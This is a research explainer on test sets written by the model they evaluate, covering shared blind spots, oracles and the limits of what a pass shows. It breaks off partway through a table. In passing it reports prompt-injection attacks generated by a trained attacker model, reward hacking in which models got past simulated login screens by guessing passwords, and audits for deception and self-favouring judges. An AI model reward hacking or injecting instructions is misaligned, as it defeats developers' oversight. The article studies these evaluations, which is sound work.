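# Test sets written by the model they evaluate: when they count as evidence of robustness

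## Test sets written by a language model, and the problem of shared blind spots

A test set is a collection of inputs used to measure how well a language model performs. For a long time people wrote these inputs themselves or took them from exams, forums and books. Language models now write many of them, especially the difficult ones. Cost is the main reason. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) points out that models reach top scores on a new benchmark within months. A new human-written set takes time and money, and may not be feasible at all for languages with little data.

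The language model that writes a test set (the author model) is often the same model that takes it (the model under test), or a close relative such as the previous version. That matters most when the test is meant to support a claim of robustness, which is a model's ability to keep giving right outputs when inputs are unusual, such as odd phrasing, rare cases or deliberate traps. A claim of robustness means little unless it names a class of inputs, since a model can cope with misspellings and still fail on double negatives. An adversarial input is one that a person or a program chose or built to make a model fail. When a developer reports that a model handled 990 of 1,000 adversarial inputs correctly, the reader needs to know who or what wrote them.

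A blind spot is a class of inputs that a model handles wrongly and does not treat as difficult. The second condition is the main problem for test sets written by a model. Suppose a model fails at long multiplication, but its text treats long multiplication as hard. It will readily produce multiplication questions when a researcher asks for hard ones, and the test will expose the weakness. But a model that misreads some construction with no sign of trouble is unlikely to include that construction in a test of hard cases. If the model being tested has the same blind spot as the model that wrote the test, which is called a shared blind spot, the test set omits the inputs that matter most, and the score is the same as if the weakness did not exist.

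### Four roles in an evaluation

Every evaluation has an author of the inputs and a model under test. Many also have a source of reference answers, which are the answers counted as correct. Something also has to mark the outputs, such as a program that compares two strings, a person, or another model, called a grader. Software engineers use the word oracle for whatever decides whether an output is right, so reference answers, programs, people and graders can all serve as oracles.

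One model can hold several of these roles at once. Xu and colleagues treat writing the inputs and grading the outputs as separate sources of error, and they also study the arrangement in which a single model does both. (They measured an advantage for the model that wrote the test, known as self-bias.)

In an invented example, a shop uses a model, M, to tell customers the last day on which they may return a parcel, which is 30 days after delivery. M's one fault is that it treats every February as having 28 days. For a parcel delivered on 15 February 2028, which is in a leap year, M answers 17 March instead of 16 March, with no sign of uncertainty. The shop wants 100 hard date questions. If its staff, who know about leap years, wrote them, they would include ten that run across 29 February.

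| Inputs from | Reference answers from | Marking by | M's score | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Calendar program | String comparison | 90 | The ten failures show |
| M | Calendar program | String comparison | 100 | No question runs across 29 February |
| Staff | M | String comparison | 100 | Ten questions do, and the answer key is wrong on all ten |
| Staff | Nobody | M | 100 | M recomputes the same wrong dates and passes them |
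| M | M | M | 100 | The questions are missing, and M would have marked them wrongly anyway |

Four of the five arrangements give a perfect score, but they don't all need the same repair. Anyone can detect the wrong answer key by running the staff's 100 questions through a calendar program, which will disagree with M's key on ten of them. A rival model with no fault would also score a suspicious 90. Checking the test set doesn't reveal missing questions, because every question M wrote is valid and every reference answer from the calendar program is right. A reviewer could check all 100 and not notice that leap years are missing, unless they thought of leap years independently.

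In practice, M might write a leap-year question by chance, because its output varies from one run to the next. A related model might have the same fault, or might have lost it in training. The overlap between two models' blind spots has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from their relatedness alone.

### Two practices from software engineering

Software engineers faced both halves of the problem long before language models existed, and two of their practices apply directly to it.

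In mutation testing, an engineer puts one small fault into a copy of a program, runs the existing tests on the copy, and repeats this with many different faults. The share of faulty copies that the tests detect measures the quality of the tests rather than of the program.

In independent verification, people who did not write a program, often from a separate organisation, check whether it does what it should. This is meant to stop the misunderstanding that caused a fault from also affecting the check that should find it.

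A perfect score means little until someone knows that the test set could have caught a faulty model, and mutation testing is one way to find out. If the shop planted the leap-year fault in a correct date program and ran M's 100 questions on it, the faulty program would pass them all, revealing the gap before anybody trusted M's score. Independent verification addresses the cause of the gap by changing who writes the test and who supplies the answers. It helps only to the extent that the new author's mistakes differ from M's.

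### From human adversaries to model authors

People were the first to write test inputs against a live model. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2020) used this method for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. Paid annotators received a passage and a target label, then tried to write a statement that the model would get wrong. The model answered immediately, so they could try again if they failed. When the model erred, other annotators checked that the writer's label was right. The researchers ran three rounds, each against a stronger model.

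Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues turned the procedure into a public web platform, *Dynabench* (2021), and extended it to question answering, sentiment and hate speech. Both projects are old and used models far weaker than today's, but their division of labour is still a useful reference point. People wrote the inputs and supplied the reference answers, other people confirmed the failures, and the model's only role was to be tested.

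Perez, Ringer and colleagues used language models to write test sets in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). They produced 154 datasets, most of which test what a model says about its own views and inclinations. For a large group of these, one model wrote short statements that somebody with a given trait would or would not agree with. A second model scored how well each statement fitted its label, and the researchers kept those with high scores. Another group covered risks from advanced AI, such as a stated wish for power or wealth. It contained roughly 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, about a third of which people wrote for comparison. For the rest, one call to a model produced the question and a separate call picked the option that counted as showing the behaviour. Crowd workers checked samples, rated them as highly relevant, and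 agreed with 90 to 100% of the labels.

That is good evidence about the items the models wrote, but it provides none about the items they didn't write, because a filter can only remove items and crowd workers can only judge the items they are shown. The models that wrote the items were also related to the models under test, since both came from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models.

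### Model-written testing in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has since published several tools of this kind. One of them, *Petri* (2025), is an open-source tool for testing behaviour. A person writes a seed instruction, which briefly describes a situation and what to look for in it. An "auditor" model, called the author model here, turns the seed into a conversation with the "target", the model under test. The auditor writes the system prompt, plays the user, invents software tools and their outputs, and can rewind the conversation to try another line. A "judge" model, the grader, then scores the transcript on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user or helping with misuse. There are no reference answers, so the grader is the only oracle.

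In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) have the model write more of the test. The researcher describes one behaviour, with or without a few example transcripts, and the tool generates the scenarios and the conversations. They recommend Bloom for behaviours such as flattery or bias, and call it less suitable for checking whether a mathematical solution is right or code works. A robustness claim about correct answers therefore needs a way to check those answers, which neither tool provides.

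Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds and a classifier that sends implausible auditor messages back for rewriting before the model under test sees them.

Developers use the same method to assess new models before release. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (a developer's report on its tests of a model) describes about 4,100 sessions for each model compared. The sessions started from about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. The table shows which models filled each role in these four evaluations.

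| Evaluation | Author model | Grader | Models under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri, October 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, o4-mini | The same five | 14 models, including GPT-5, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Bloom, December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 16 models; in one case study, four Claude models including Opus 4.1 |
| Petri 2.0, January 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 | Recent frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro |
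| Audit of Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and a "helpful-only" variant of it | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1, with other Claude models for comparison |

The columns always overlap somewhat, but how much this matters varies. In the first Petri study, each model's score is an average over all 25 pairings of auditor and judge. Anthropic chose that design to dilute the preferences of any one model, and the scores gave slight evidence that some judges favour models from their own family. Averaging helps against favouritism, but it can't add a scenario that none of the five auditors would have played out. In the Bloom case study, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote scenarios, graded transcripts and was one of the models tested, and the behaviour being tested was a model's tendency to favour itself.

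In the audit of Mythos 5.1, the model's direct predecessor both wrote the tests and graded them. Anthropic publishes a list of seven potential blind spots of this audit, including that most sessions are in English and that very long conversations get limited coverage. The list doesn't mention that the investigator is closely related to the model under test, though it probably should.

The handwritten scenarios are a safeguard because the author model can't leave out a topic entirely if a person has put it on the list, although the model still determines how the conversation goes. Anthropic also had a practical reason to write them by hand. In 2025 it found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch but much better at producing variants of a scenario that a person had framed. When a model does generate the scenarios, the choice of model affects what the test covers.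 Gupta and colleagues had different models write single-turn political questions. GPT-5's questions were largely neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model they tried.

Test sets written by a model also have a narrower range of wording. Anthropic compared messages from Petri's simulated users with real conversations and found that the simulated messages used the word "curious" 233 times as often and contained 5.8 times as many questions per message. These differences appeared even though the auditor was told to write casually, with lowercase letters and imperfect spelling. Good behaviour towards these simulated users is therefore weaker evidence about behaviour towards users who write differently.

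Anthropic reports that Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the company's automated audit as the most comprehensive alignment test it runs. Anthropic has also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that the tool stays independent of any AI developer. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version, is a collaboration with the institute's red team and comes with more than 170 seeds. Whoever runs the tool still has to pick an auditor model, and that choice determines whether the model writing the tests is related to the model being tested. These examples all come from one developer and the public tools that grew out of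 its work. They show that model-written testing is routine at that developer and has spread to at least one government institute, but not what share of all test sets models now write.

According to the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic found during training that some of its simulated computer tasks rewarded the model for getting past obstacles in unintended ways, such as guessing the password at a login screen. Anthropic had tested the tasks in advance with older, less capable models, which missed certain loopholes, and it had not rechecked older tasks after improving its checks. A later audit flagged around half of the computer-use environments. Strictly, this is not a shared blind spot, because the check was of a set of tasks and the older models missed the loopholes for lack of ability. But the clean result from the first check, like M's perfect score on its own 100 questions, did not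 rule out problems that the models involved had missed.

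## What a failure shows and what a pass shows

Whoever builds a test set must first decide which claim it should support. Four claims are common, and each needs different evidence. The table shows how each claim applies to the shop whose model, M, treats every February as having 28 days.

| Claim | The shop's version | What it needs besides model-written inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A fault exists | M gets some return dates wrong | An oracle that depends on neither the author model nor M |
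| The failure rate in use is at most r | M gives a wrong date to at most 1 customer in 100 | Inputs in the proportions in which customers ask them, or a correction for the difference that leaves out no part of real use |
| The model improved after a fix | The retrained M makes fewer mistakes than the old one | New inputs, and a reason to think the fix did no harm where the author model doesn't look |
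| One model is more robust than another | M makes fewer mistakes than its rival, N | An author model that reaches the weak spots of both equally well |

If the oracle is sound, a model-written test set can establish on its own that a fault exists. The other three claims also depend on inputs the model did not write, and the test set provides no evidence about those.

Researchers vary in how much they claim. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) is a set of problems that are easy for people but hard for models for text and images. Its makers call it a stress test and advise against using it as a thorough assessment of reliability, because it is small and overrepresents some kinds of problem.

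*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) makes a broader claim, about a system that predicts which of two research ideas will work better. The researchers tested whether the system relied on superficial features, such as how complicated an idea looks. For each feature, they split the test items by whether it pointed to the right answer, then compared the system's accuracy on the two groups. They designed three of these tests by hand and had a language model propose many more. Accuracy differed little between the groups, and they concluded that the system was generally robust. The results are reasonable evidence of robustness to each feature they tested. They don't establish general robustness, because however many of these tests the system passes, it could still rely on a feature that neither the researchers nor the language model thought of.

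### Why a failure counts whoever wrote the input

Suppose M writes the question about a delivery on 15 February 2028 and gives its usual wrong answer. A calendar program gives a different answer, so M has a fault. The proof consists of the question, the answer and the calendar, so it would be the same if a customer had asked the question.

The oracle has to be right, since a wrong reference answer can make a correct output count as a failure. The input must also be one that the model is supposed to handle. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) defines failure relative to a specification, and a program may do anything with an input that the specification doesn't cover. M's answer to a question about a parcel delivered on 30 February can't be judged a pass or a failure unless the shop has decided what M should reply.

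One failure also doesn't show how large the fault is. In their formal work, Frankl and colleagues use the term "failure region" for the set of failing inputs that one change to a program repairs. They avoid the word "fault" because many different changes can repair the same failure, and each would define a different fault. From a single wrong date, the shop can't tell whether M fails only in 2028 or in every leap year. An author model is useful because it can write fifty variants of a known failure with little effort, and every variant that fails is further proof.

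### Why a pass depends on the author

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave the classic statement of this asymmetry in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970). He considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2^54 possible multiplications would have taken more than 10,000 years, so any feasible test covers a negligible fraction of them and may miss whole classes of critical cases. He concluded that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...".

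Dijkstra also considered a remedy that resembles model-written testing. Some people had proposed "automatic test case generators" to exercise programs more extensively. In *On the reliability of programs*, he doubted that they would help, because testers would still miss whole classes of critical cases. His own solution, there and in *The Humble Programmer*, was to develop each program together with a proof that it is correct. Nobody can yet do that for a large language model, so its testers have to work out how much evidence a pass provides.

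A pass is some evidence of correctness. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that testing can prove correctness when there are few enough inputs to test them all, and that a pass at least covers the input tested. But a language model's output can vary between runs, so one pass doesn't show that the model will always pass on that input. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, count a program as correct on an input only if it is correct every time.

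A likelihood ratio puts a number on the value of a pass. It is the probability of a result if the fault exists, divided by the probability of the same result if it doesn't. Multiplying the odds that the fault exists by this ratio gives the new odds. If only this fault could have caused a verified failure, the second probability is zero, the ratio is infinite and no doubt remains. For T passes in a row, and assuming for simplicity that the model has no other faults, the ratio is

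(1 − d)^T

Here d, the detection rate, is the chance that one input from this author exposes the fault. It is the product of three numbers:

- the share of the author's inputs that fall in the affected region
- the share of those inputs on which the model fails
- the chance that the oracle rejects a wrong output.

If any of them is zero, the ratio is 1 and the passes change nothing. Bertolino and Strigini call the third number the oracle's coverage. They note that most researchers assume it is perfect, although an automated oracle can usually check only some of the conditions for a correct output.

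*Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) formalizes the zero case for deployed language models. If two deployments produce the same outputs on every input in a test suite, no test on those outputs can distinguish them, however many samples it uses. A better grader doesn't help, because it receives the same outputs.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a fault that makes it fail on half the inputs in some region. The model then passes 1,000 inputs, and the oracle judges every one correctly.

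| Share of the author's inputs in the region | Detection rate d | Chance of 1,000 passes if the fault exists | Probability of the fault afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 61% | 38% |
| None | 0 | 100% | 50% |

The reader usually doesn't know which row applies. Say there is a 30% chance that the author shares the blind spot and writes nothing in the region, and a 70% chance that it puts 2% of its inputs there. The 1,000 passes then lower the probability of the fault from 50% to 23%. A million more passes would leave it at 23%, because the remaining doubt is whether the author shares the blind spot, and more passes on inputs from the same author can't resolve that.

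### An example with three regions

In another invented example, a model has two weak regions. Region A makes up 1% of real use. Region B makes up 2% and is a blind spot that the model shares with the test set's author. The model fails on half the inputs in each region and on 0.1% of all other inputs. The author knows that inputs in region A are hard and writes a lot of them.

| Region | Share of real use | Model's failure rate | Contribution to failures in use | Share of author's inputs | Contribution to failures on the test set |
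|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 60% | 30% |
| B | 2% | 50% | 1% | None | None |
| The rest | 97% | 0.1% | 0.097% | 40% | 0.04% |
| Total | 100% | | About 1.6% | 100% | 30.04% |

A difficult test set does not necessarily give a conservative estimate of the failure rate in use. Here the model fails about 19 times as often on the test set as in use, so a reader could easily take the score for a worst case. After the developer completely repairs region A, the failure rate drops to 0.04% on the test set but only to about 1.1% in use. The test set now understates the failure rate by a factor of about 27, although the author writes the same mix of inputs as before.

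The author was still very good at finding region A. Frankl and colleagues compare debug testing, which looks for failures where testers expect them, with operational testing, which samples inputs as they occur in use. In their simplest model, a program has one failure region, and the developer repairs it as soon as a test hits it. If the region causes failures in a share q of real use, and each debug test has probability d of hitting it, the expected failure rate is q(1 − d)^T after T debug tests and q(1 − q)^T after T operational tests. Debug testing therefore gives a lower expected failure rate whenever d is larger than q.

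For region A, d is 30% and q is 0.5%. Nine inputs from the author have about a 95% chance of exposing it, whereas a random sample of real use would need about 600 inputs for the same chance. For region B, d is zero and q is 1%, so the author's inputs would never expose it, but about 300 random inputs from real use have a 95% chance of doing so.

### What no failures in 1,000 inputs shows

A developer whose model passes every test may want to report an upper limit on its failure rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended a simple formula, the rule of three, to surgeons who had never seen a particular complication. If none of n patients had the complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n, provided n is above 30. The 3 comes from solving (1 − r)^n = 0.05, where r is the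 failure rate at which n passes in a row would still have a 5% chance. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so r is about 3/n. For 1,000 inputs with no failures, the limit is 0.3%.

Suppose the repaired model is now tested on 1,000 new inputs from the same author. It has a 67% chance of passing them all, and the developer would then report a failure rate of at most 0.3%. That limit holds for inputs written the way this author writes them, where the actual rate is 0.04%. But the model fails 1.1% of the time in use, nearly four times the reported limit. With a random sample of 1,000 inputs from real use, the chance of seeing no failures would have been about 1 in 60,000. Frankl and colleagues write that the chance of hitting a failure with inputs chosen any other way bears "no necessary relation" to the failure rate in use.

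A developer who knows how common each region is in use can correct for the author's preferences. About 600 of the 1,000 inputs fell in region A and 400 in the rest, so the rule of three gives upper limits of 0.5% and 0.75% on their failure rates. Weighted by their shares of real use, these contribute about 0.7 percentage points. Region B has no test inputs, so its failure rate could be as high as 100%, which adds 2 points at its share of use and brings the overall limit to 2.7%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three because its limits are pessimistic and the excess builds up when people combine several, so 2.7% is probably too high. A better formula would lower the 0.7 points but not the 2 points from region B. A bigger problem is that the developer can make this correction only after learning that region B exists.

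In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different problem, test questions that have leaked into a model's training data. Measuring how well a model performs in a given use generally takes fresh random samples from that use, unless a few inputs make up most of the traffic. For example, people who use a transit agency's chatbot will often ask the price of a monthly pass, so that question belongs in the test even if the model saw it in training. An author model told to write hard questions would probably leave it out.

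Some real use is concentrated like this. Talwar cites an analysis in which 66 tasks accounted for more than 30% of real ChatGPT prompts. A developer could check all 66 directly, but a region making up 2% of use could easily lie outside them.

### Claims of improvement and comparison

In the three-region example, the repair improved the model, but by much less than the test result suggested. The same result could also occur if the model had become worse. If retraining had raised the failure rate in region B from 50% to 80%, the failure rate in use would have risen from 1.6% to 1.7%, while the failure rate on the test set would still have fallen from 30.04% to 0.04%.

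Frankl and colleagues assume that a fix removes some failures and adds none, though they acknowledge that this isn't always true of programs. The assumption is riskier for a language model, because retraining changes weights that the model also uses for unrelated inputs. Bertolino and Strigini describe a stricter practice for software that has to be extremely reliable, in which testing starts again from scratch after any fix because nobody can be sure that the fix made the program more reliable. With a language model, the new round also needs new inputs. If the old ones were used in the retraining, the model may pass them without having learned anything general.

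Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a rival model, N, handles region B correctly but fails on half of region A, and otherwise performs like the repaired model. N fails about 0.6% of the time in use, roughly half as often as the repaired model. On the author's test set, N fails on 30.04% of inputs and the repaired model fails on 0.04%.

A test set can rank models correctly even when it gets their failure rates wrong. Talwar points to image-recognition models that scored noticeably lower on fresh samples than on established benchmarks but stayed in largely the same order. The researchers had collected the fresh images by the original procedure, without aiming them at any particular model.

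The ranking of models is less stable when the test does target a particular model. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) took four existing English test sets and removed the items that were easy for a chosen model. They repeated this with 18 filtering models. The ranking of the tested models changed with the filtering model, even after they excluded cases where the tested and filtering models shared a base model. Those models are weak by today's standards, and the filtering models selected items rather than writing them. Still, the result is a good reason to repeat any comparison on a test set written by a second, unrelated model before believing the ranking.

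### Two views of self-written tests

Frankl and colleagues find that a testing method that finds many failures can leave a program less reliable than one that finds few, if most of the failures it finds almost never happen in use. Their analysis therefore only partly supports what they call the debugger's intuition, the belief that deliberately looking for failures is the cost-effective way to make software reliable. A related view is that any failure found is worth having, whatever its source. But their analysis weighs failures only by frequency, and they point out that the consequences can vary greatly. A medical chatbot that very rarely recommends ten times the right dose has a fault worth finding, even if it adds little to the overall failure rate.

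Some evidence from programming supports the opposing view, that tests a model writes for itself give false assurance. LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of coding problems, uses language models to help generate test inputs and runs known correct solutions to get the expected outputs. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took model-written solutions that had passed these tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming website. LeetCode's own tests found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones. The expected outputs in LiveCodeBench came from correct solutions, so the weakness was probably in the inputs. The result doesn't show whether the models that wrote the inputs and the solutions had the same blind spots or the tests were simply too weak. Ma and colleagues also found that adding more tests of the same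 kind brings diminishing returns.

Both views can be right about the same test set, because one is about whether faults exist and the other is about how often the model fails. The opposite approach has also been criticized for giving false assurance. Beizer said that Cleanroom, a software development method that generally replaces debug testing with random samples of expected use, leads to false confidence.

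For most purposes a developer can run both kinds of test. The shop could have M or another model write hard date questions to find faults, and separately take 300 questions at random from its customers' messages to estimate the failure rate. It should report the two results separately, because a combined score would describe neither. Sampling stops being practical when failures are very rare but serious. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens at most once in a million uses, the shop would need three million questions from real use with no failures. Deliberate searching is then the only practical way to find the fault, but a search that finds nothing puts no limit on how often the fault occurs.

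## Whether a model can write inputs that it fails

A deliberate search for faults works only if the author model writes inputs that the model under test gets wrong. When the two are the same model, it can arrive at such inputs in three ways, and only one of them, foresight, requires it to predict its own mistakes. The other two are therefore not open to the objection that a model that can tell where it goes wrong should be able to avoid the mistake.

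| Method | How it works | What it needs | Effect of a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight | The model predicts what it will get wrong and writes that | A correct estimate of its own weaknesses | Blocks it, since the model doesn't recognise the weakness |
| Search | The model writes many drafts, answers them all and keeps the failures | Some drafts in the weak region, and an oracle without the same fault | Blocks it only if the drafts avoid the region or the oracle makes the same mistake |
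| Construction | The model joins easy parts with known answers into a hard problem | Correct answers to the parts | Blocks it if the fault is in a part, but not if it appears only when the parts are combined |

The shop's model, M, ignores leap years. If the staff asked it for dates that it would get wrong, M would probably write about New Year or the lengths of the other months, and then answer those questions correctly. Search would work better. If M picked delivery dates at random from a four-year period, it would fail on about 20 of 1,000 drafts, because at least 30 of the 1,461 dates have a return period that runs across 29 February. A calendar program would find those failures. Construction wouldn't help, because M could build a long question out of one-day steps but would also get the step from 28 February 2028 wrong.

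### Predicting its own errors

*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) tested whether 15 models, from small open ones to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could predict their own responses. A language model can't run itself to see what it would answer, so it has to estimate. In the first of three tasks, each model listed five words that it associated with a target word. In a separate session, it predicted which of several words it had listed. The best model, o4-mini, was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. In the second task, the models predicted whether they would answer each of about 1,000 requests, some of them harmful. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 32% of the time. For nearly all the models, most errors were on requests that they predicted they would refuse but then answered.

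The third task is closest to what a test author does. The models sorted groups of four questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, from easiest to hardest. Ezra and colleagues then had each model answer the questions. They counted a question as easier if the model got it right, and used the length of the answer to break ties. GPT-4.1 did best, putting 73% of pairs in the right order, where guessing would give 50%. Larger models scored around 70% and smaller ones around 60%. Models that reason at length before answering sorted about as well as comparable models without this ability (68.3% against 68.7% on average), although the reasoning models answered more of the questions correctly (88.2% against 80.1%).

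These scores are only indirect evidence about errors. If a model answers 88% of questions correctly and its errors are independent, it will get both questions right or both wrong in about 79% of pairs. In those pairs the order depends only on answer length, so the task mostly measures whether a model can predict which answer will be longer.

A small added experiment in the paper's conclusions bears more directly on test writing. Ezra and colleagues asked each model to write a multiple-choice question that it would probably fail, give the correct answer and explain why it expected to fail. Nearly all the models wrote factual questions, which they then answered correctly. A small Llama model asked for the capital of France and explained that it might choose Berlin. Claude 3.7 Sonnet asked for the exact value of the gravitational constant, and Gemini 2.5 Pro asked which "berry" is not a true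 berry. The paper gives examples but no counts, so this is weak evidence about how often models fail at the task.

Some questions are much easier to set than to answer, so a model could supply a correct answer that it later fails to find, although this sounds contradictory. For example, it could multiply two large prime numbers and ask for the factors, or shuffle a list and ask for the original order. None of the models tried anything like this or objected that the request was impossible.

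Newer models are not clearly better at predicting which tasks they will fail. Barkan (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model tested was overconfident about its chance of success, although most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at making this distinction, except among Claude models. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) also found systematic overconfidence in models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), small models are overconfident on all kinds of tasks, and larger models are overconfident on difficult tasks, which are the ones a test author most needs to identify.

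Predicting success on one task is easier than predicting which kinds of task are hard. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, 2026) tested whether 33 models that answer questions about images could do the latter. It asked each model to predict its accuracy on tasks such as counting objects or reading text, then compared the tasks in pairs. The open models' predictions identified the harder task in 52% of cases, weighted by the size of the gap. The average accuracy of other models identified it in 94%. More accurate models were no better at predicting which task was harder.

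The study included several proprietary models from 2026. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted an overall accuracy of 86% and achieved 87%, but the task it predicted would be its worst was one of its best, at 94%. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the only proprietary model whose predictions beat the average of other models (85% against 70%). But when the researchers asked it directly which of two tasks it would do better on, it was right only 49% of the time.

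A developer who wants to know what a model finds hard would therefore learn more from other models' results than from asking the model. Those results show the difficulties that models share, but not the weaknesses of one particular model, which its stated predictions also barely reflected. Kim and Moon found that the probability a model assigns to its own answers, averaged over five questions of each kind, was a better guide to those weaknesses. The model has to attempt the questions, but nobody has to mark the answers. After they removed what is hard for every model, the correlation was a modest 0.26, compared with 0.12 for the predictions.

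Behavioural tests give similar results. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, how often they would, for example, abandon a correct answer when a user objects. Across nine evaluations, the correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, but their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their own behaviour just as well (0.28). The frontier models were no better than the others at identifying their own tendencies. The models also reported less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. If a model also relies on its idea of AI agents in general when it writes scenarios in which it expects to misbehave, the scenarios will reflect the usual failings of AI assistants and may miss its own.

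### Writing many drafts and keeping the failures

Searching for failures means testing the model on candidate inputs instead of relying on its own estimate of what it will fail. In an early version, the Self-Challenge framework, people found the first failures. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *See What LLMs Cannot Answer*, searched the internet and earlier studies and collected 189 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong. GPT-4 summarised them as 14 patterns, such as complex counting tasks, and wrote 40 new questions for each. People judged its answers, and GPT-4 used their feedback to rewrite the patterns. After two rounds, the researchers had dropped the patterns that mostly produced questions GPT-4 could answer, which left eight. GPT-4 used these to write 2,400 questions, of which the researchers kept 1,835. It answered 45% of those correctly.

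The paper's conclusion that language models can identify their flaws autonomously goes too far, because people found the original failures and judged the answers. GPT-4 turned a few known failures into many related ones, so a weakness that nobody had reported could enter the test only by chance. GPT-4 also needed a topic in the prompt to keep its questions from becoming alike.

Later systems have automated more of the process, and some of them would hide or discard a shared blind spot. *ProEval* (2026) includes prompts that show a model some problems that AI models have failed and ask it to write a similar one. The model must also solve its new problem to supply the reference answer, so any mistake it makes goes into the answer key. In *Ask-E* (2026), the author model tries out questions on two solver models before writing a final one. The final question succeeds only if some of the evaluated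 models answer it correctly and others don't. This rule makes sense for telling models apart, but it gives no credit for a question that every model gets wrong.

The same problem arises in a training method that uses only one model. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai et al., 2025) has a model write arithmetic problems and answer each one several times. The method treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the model for writing problems on which its answers partly disagree. If M wrote date questions under this scheme, it would give the same wrong date every time for a leap-year question, and the scheme would reject the question as too easy. The researchers acknowledge that the model is equally prone to error as author and as solver.

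In *MathDuels* (2026), each of 19 models writes 30 mathematics problems that only the other 18 attempt, so the study does not test whether a model can fail its own problems.

Even with a good oracle, what a search finds depends on which inputs the model drafts. Blandfort and Pawar also measured models' behaviour on scenarios generated from a description of each evaluation. The rates on these scenarios correlated only weakly (0.14) with the rates on the actual evaluations, and showing the generator the actual test items didn't help. The correlation was higher, at 0.56, for an evaluation of whether models act against their instructions or their users' interests. Generated scenarios can reveal real failures but still be a poor guide to where a model fails most.

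OpenAI has used search on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to write prompt injections, which are instructions placed in a model's input to divert it from what its developer or user wants. OpenAI started with the weights of GPT-5.5 and rewarded the new model for successful attacks on a range of models, including GPT-5.5. The resulting model, GPT-Red, found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. A model can therefore write inputs that a close relative fails, at least after extensive training and with the chance to try out drafts.

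In scenarios from a 2025 public competition, GPT-5.5 did about as well as human attackers when it had to write a single attack without testing it. It did considerably better when it could first try drafts on the model under test, and GPT-Red did better still. Training against several models also mattered, because in early runs against a single model the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks.

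OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red's success rate in those scenarios fell below 4%. That figure applies to the kind of attacks GPT-Red writes, many of which GPT-5.6 had trained on. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in tests that used particularly strong attacks or datasets OpenAI had kept out of training. It also resisted all the human-written attacks from the competition. This is useful evidence because neither model wrote those attacks, although people had aimed them at older models. Wallace and colleagues note that people may find classes of attack that GPT-Red does not try.

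### Building a hard problem from easy parts

Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025) observe in *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* that if a model writes a problem and then solves it to get the answer, the problem is one it can solve. Their method, CHASE, instead starts with a simple problem whose answer is known and adds to it in small steps, so the model writing the problem never has to solve the finished version.

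For mathematics, one model acts as the generator. It separates the facts in a school-level word problem from the question, then writes a new fact and a new question that depend on the old answer without stating it. In the table, the step with Jill comes from the paper and the other two are invented.

| Step | Fact | Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Jack has 7 pens and gives away 3 | How many does Jack have now? | 7 − 3 | 4 |
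| First addition | Jill has three times as many pens as Jack has now | How many does Jill have? | 3 × 4 | 12 |
| Second addition | Sam has 5 fewer pens than Jill | How many does Sam have? | 12 − 5 | 7 |
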